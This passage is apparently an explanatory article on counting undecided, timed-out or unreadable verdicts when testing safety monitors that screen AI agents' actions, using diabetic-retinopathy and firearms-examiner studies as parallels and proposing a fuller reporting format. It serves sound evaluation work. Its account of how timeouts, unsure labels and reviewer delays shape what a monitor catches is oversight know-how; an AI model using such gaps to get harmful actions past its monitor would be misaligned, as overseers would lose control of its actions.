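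Whether the objection holds depends on why the results are unclear. An outage that stops a monitor for an hour affects easy and hard cases alike, so a tester who wants to know how well the monitor judges actions can leave those cases out. But a monitor tends to be unsure about the cases it would get wrong. The check that runs a monitor with and without its "unsure" label can show whether a particular monitor does this. Unclear heart scans are probably like unsure verdicts, since a doctor who had to interpret a scan obscured by calcium would presumably make more mistakes than usual.

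Leaving out undecided cases can give a fair picture of the monitor's judgment, but it doesn't show how the system around the monitor performs. Actions that arrive during an outage still either run or stay blocked, and the overseer needs to know how many of them were harmful.

### When better evidence lowers the score

Counting undecided cases as positive has its own drawback. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, for example, two doctors checked photographs for signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. In the main analysis, unreadable photographs counted as positive because those patients would go to an eye clinic.

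| Photographs | Doctor | Diseased eyes caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pupils | 1 | 82.7% | 29.6% |
| Ordinary pupils | 2 | 78.3% | 23.8% |
| Widened pupils | 1 | 79.3% | 10.8% |
| Widened pupils | 2 | 78.0% | 8.5% |

Widening the pupils cut false alarms by almost two-thirds, probably because it left fewer photographs unreadable. But the catch rate didn't improve, and for one doctor it was slightly lower, though that difference could be chance. Some of the diseased eyes caught in the ordinary photographs may have been caught only because the doctor, who saw no disease, referred the patient because the picture was bad.

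The example's monitor gets the same kind of credit, because its 90% catch rate with blocking includes six harmful actions that it did not recognise as harmful. Suppose an improved version decides all 440 undecided actions, and gets 5 of the 6 harmful ones and 430 of the 434 harmless ones right. Its catch rate would fall to 85%, but it would stop only 52 harmless actions a day instead of 482. A tester who published only the catch rate would report the improved version as worse.

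### The dispute over "inconclusive" in firearms tests

Firearms examiners compare marks on spent cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them. They can answer "identification", "elimination" or "inconclusive", and researchers have argued for years about how to count the third answer. *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) reports a test at the Ames Laboratory in the United States. Each of 218 examiners received 15 sets of cartridge cases and, in each set, compared one questioned case with three from a known gun. In five sets all the cases came from the same gun, and in ten the questioned case came from a different one. All 25 guns were the same model.

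When the guns differed, examiners gave 1,421 eliminations, 735 inconclusive answers and 22 false identifications. When the gun was the same, 11 of their 1,090 answers were inconclusive and 4 were false eliminations.

| How "inconclusive" counts | False identifications, different guns | False eliminations, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Not an error, but stays in the total | 22 of 2,178 (1.0%) | 4 of 1,090 (0.4%) |
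| Left out | 22 of 1,443 (1.5%) | 4 of 1,079 (0.4%) |
| As an error | 757 of 2,178 (35%) | 15 of 1,090 (1.4%) |

Baldwin and colleagues included inconclusive answers in the total and reported a rate of about 1%. In a passage quoted in a commentary by Kaye, the 2016 report by the US president's science advisers gave the rate as 1 in 66, which matches the 1.5% that results from leaving inconclusive answers out.

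The strongest reason for suspicion is that examiners answered "inconclusive" on 34% of the comparisons between different guns but only 1% of those involving the same gun. Poor marks can't explain the difference, because examiners judged only about 2% of the known cartridge cases unusable, and sets with an unusable case were about equally common in both groups (6.8% and 6.1%). Many examiners seem to have answered "inconclusive" when the evidence pointed to different guns.

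Habits and laboratory rules explain much of the pattern. On the comparisons between different guns, 96 examiners never answered "inconclusive", while 45 gave that answer all ten times and so could not have made a false identification. Those 45 gave about 450 of the 735 inconclusive answers. Some examiners said they could not report an elimination when all the guns were the same model, presumably because their laboratories allow one only when the guns differ in design.

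*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024) traces the dispute to 2019, when Dror and Langenburg complained that nobody could tell whether an inconclusive answer was justified. In 2020 Dror and Scurich proposed counting such answers as errors when they don't meet established criteria. Without such a rule, an examiner can keep a perfect record by answering "inconclusive" to every difficult comparison.

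In a later study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) report false-positive rates of 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases. *A call for open science in forensics* (2024) objects that examiners were inconclusive on well over 40% of the comparisons, which the low error rates do not show. Each examiner privately decides how much evidence is enough for a definite answer, and that threshold affects the measured accuracy.

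Other researchers reply that an inconclusive answer isn't an error in itself. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) defend a study of handwriting examiners that counted inconclusive answers as neither correct nor incorrect. Kukucka had objected that this in effect made them correct. Hicklin and colleagues respond that inconclusive answers don't add to the rate of correct decisions.

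In the Ames data, this method gives 1% false identifications, 65% correct eliminations and 34% inconclusive answers. Reporting all three figures doesn't mislead readers, but quoting the 1% alone does, because it suggests that examiners were right the other 99% of the time.

Inconclusive answers can also be useful evidence. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) found that an inconclusive answer made it more likely that different guns had fired the cartridges, and they urged prosecutors to disclose such answers to the defence. In the Ames test, inconclusive answers were about 33 times as common when the guns differed as when they were the same. Counting every inconclusive answer as an error, or leaving them all out, would hide this evidence.

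*Blind testing in firearms*, which describes tests that a laboratory hid among its examiners' ordinary cases, takes a middle position. Examiners must be able to answer "inconclusive", because current methods can't settle every comparison. But if a test case's designers intended a definite answer, the laboratory should investigate an inconclusive one as a possible error.

The earlier check of a monitor's "unsure" label follows the same principle, since it separates test cases that can be decided using the record from those that can't. That is enough to judge the monitor, but to judge the whole system, the tester must also find out what the user wanted in each ambiguous case and whether the system did it.

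### Missing verdicts in a published monitor test

Anthropic's March 2026 account of its Claude Code monitor gives error rates for each stage and the number of actions in each test set. It does not report how many actions, if any, got no verdict, or how the company counted them. The account also leaves out part of the method, because the fast filter's miss rate of 6.6% on 52 actions doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses. No smaller number of actions would give 6.6% either, so Anthropic can't have reached it simply by dropping cases from a single run. It more likely averaged several runs.

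With only 52 harmful actions, a few missing verdicts would noticeably change the miss rate. Suppose the full pipeline missed 9 and gave no verdict on another 3. The miss rate would be 17% if the tester counted those 3 as blocked, 18% if the tester excluded them and 23% if the tester counted them as misses.

The false-alarm rate is even more sensitive to undecided cases because it is so low. At 0.4%, the monitor stops about 40 of 10,000 harmless actions. If another 50 got no verdict and the software blocked them, as Claude Code does, the share of harmless actions stopped would more than double to 0.9%.

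Two tests described earlier show that the way undecided cases are counted can distort the results. In the test by Yang and colleagues, a stronger model looked excellent because missing verdicts led to blocks. In *Unread or Unenforced*, counting unreadable replies as "safe" made a very strict guard look useless.

### What a test report should contain

A report on a monitor should begin with separate counts for harmful and harmless actions, and give the cause of each undecided result. Suppose the causes in the running example are as follows.

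| Result | Cause | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | | 2 | 9,498 |
| Flagged | | 12 | 48 |
| Unsure verdict | Score near the threshold | 2 | 250 |
| Unsure verdict | Vague instruction | 4 | 134 |
| No verdict | Timeout | 0 | 40 |
| No verdict | Unreadable reply | 0 | 10 |

Readers can use these counts to calculate the error rates under any rule they prefer. Cases with vague instructions were harmful more often here (2.9%) than cases with scores near the threshold (0.8%), though a real test would need far more harmful actions to establish such a difference.

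Testers should count undecided cases separately for harmful and harmless actions, because test sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful actions than ordinary work does. The monitor in the example is undecided much more often on harmful actions, so on a test set where half the actions were harmful, it would be undecided on 17% of all actions. An overseer who expected the same share in daily use would plan for about 1,700 reviews a day instead of 440.

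The report should then give results for each way an overseer might respond to an undecided case. In the two escalation rows below, the reviewer wrongly stops 2% of harmless actions.

| Response to undecided actions | Harmful actions caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 60% | 0.48% |
| Block | 90% | 4.8% |
| Escalate to a reviewer who misses 5% | 88.5% | 0.57% |
| Escalate to a reviewer who misses 86.4% | 64% | 0.57% |

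If a system responds differently to different causes, for example by blocking after a timeout and escalating an unsure verdict, the report needs a row for that combination. It should also say how often the software retried and give results before and after the retries. A tester can measure all this only by running the complete system with its real time limits, because a monitor with unlimited time to answer in a test will never time out, however often it does in use.

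The escalation rows depend on the reviewer, so the report should include the reviewer's miss and false-alarm rates on undecided cases and the number of cases each rate is based on. It should also count the cases that reviewers don't answer in time. In the earlier queue, about 19% of cases would miss a one-hour deadline. If those actions stay blocked, the false-alarm rate with the better reviewer rises from 0.57% to about 1.4%, and most of the harmless actions the system stops are ones nobody reviewed in time.

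Sometimes investigators can't establish whether a test action was harmful. For medical cases where the reference test is unclear, Pavlou and colleagues suggest a third column. Such cases made up only 0.1% of the heart-scan review, according to Ma and colleagues. They are likely to be more common with agents, since whether an action was harmful often depends on what a user meant. The report should show the error rates twice, counting these cases first as harmful and then as harmless.

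The report should also name the monitor's version. *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing*, a 2024 analysis that again counted unclear heart scans conservatively, found that most of the unclear scans came from 14 studies with older scanners. These studies lowered the pooled accuracy, so the published figures probably understate a newer scanner's accuracy.

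Finally, testers should choose the main counting rule before they see the results. Pavlou and colleagues warn that researchers who pick a test's threshold after looking at the data tend to overstate its accuracy, and a tester who picks among five counting rules after seeing the results could do the same. In the running example, a tester could report the 90% catch rate of the system that blocks undecided actions alongside the 0.48% false-alarm rate of the system that lets them run. Both figures would be correct, but only a system with a perfect reviewer could achieve them together.
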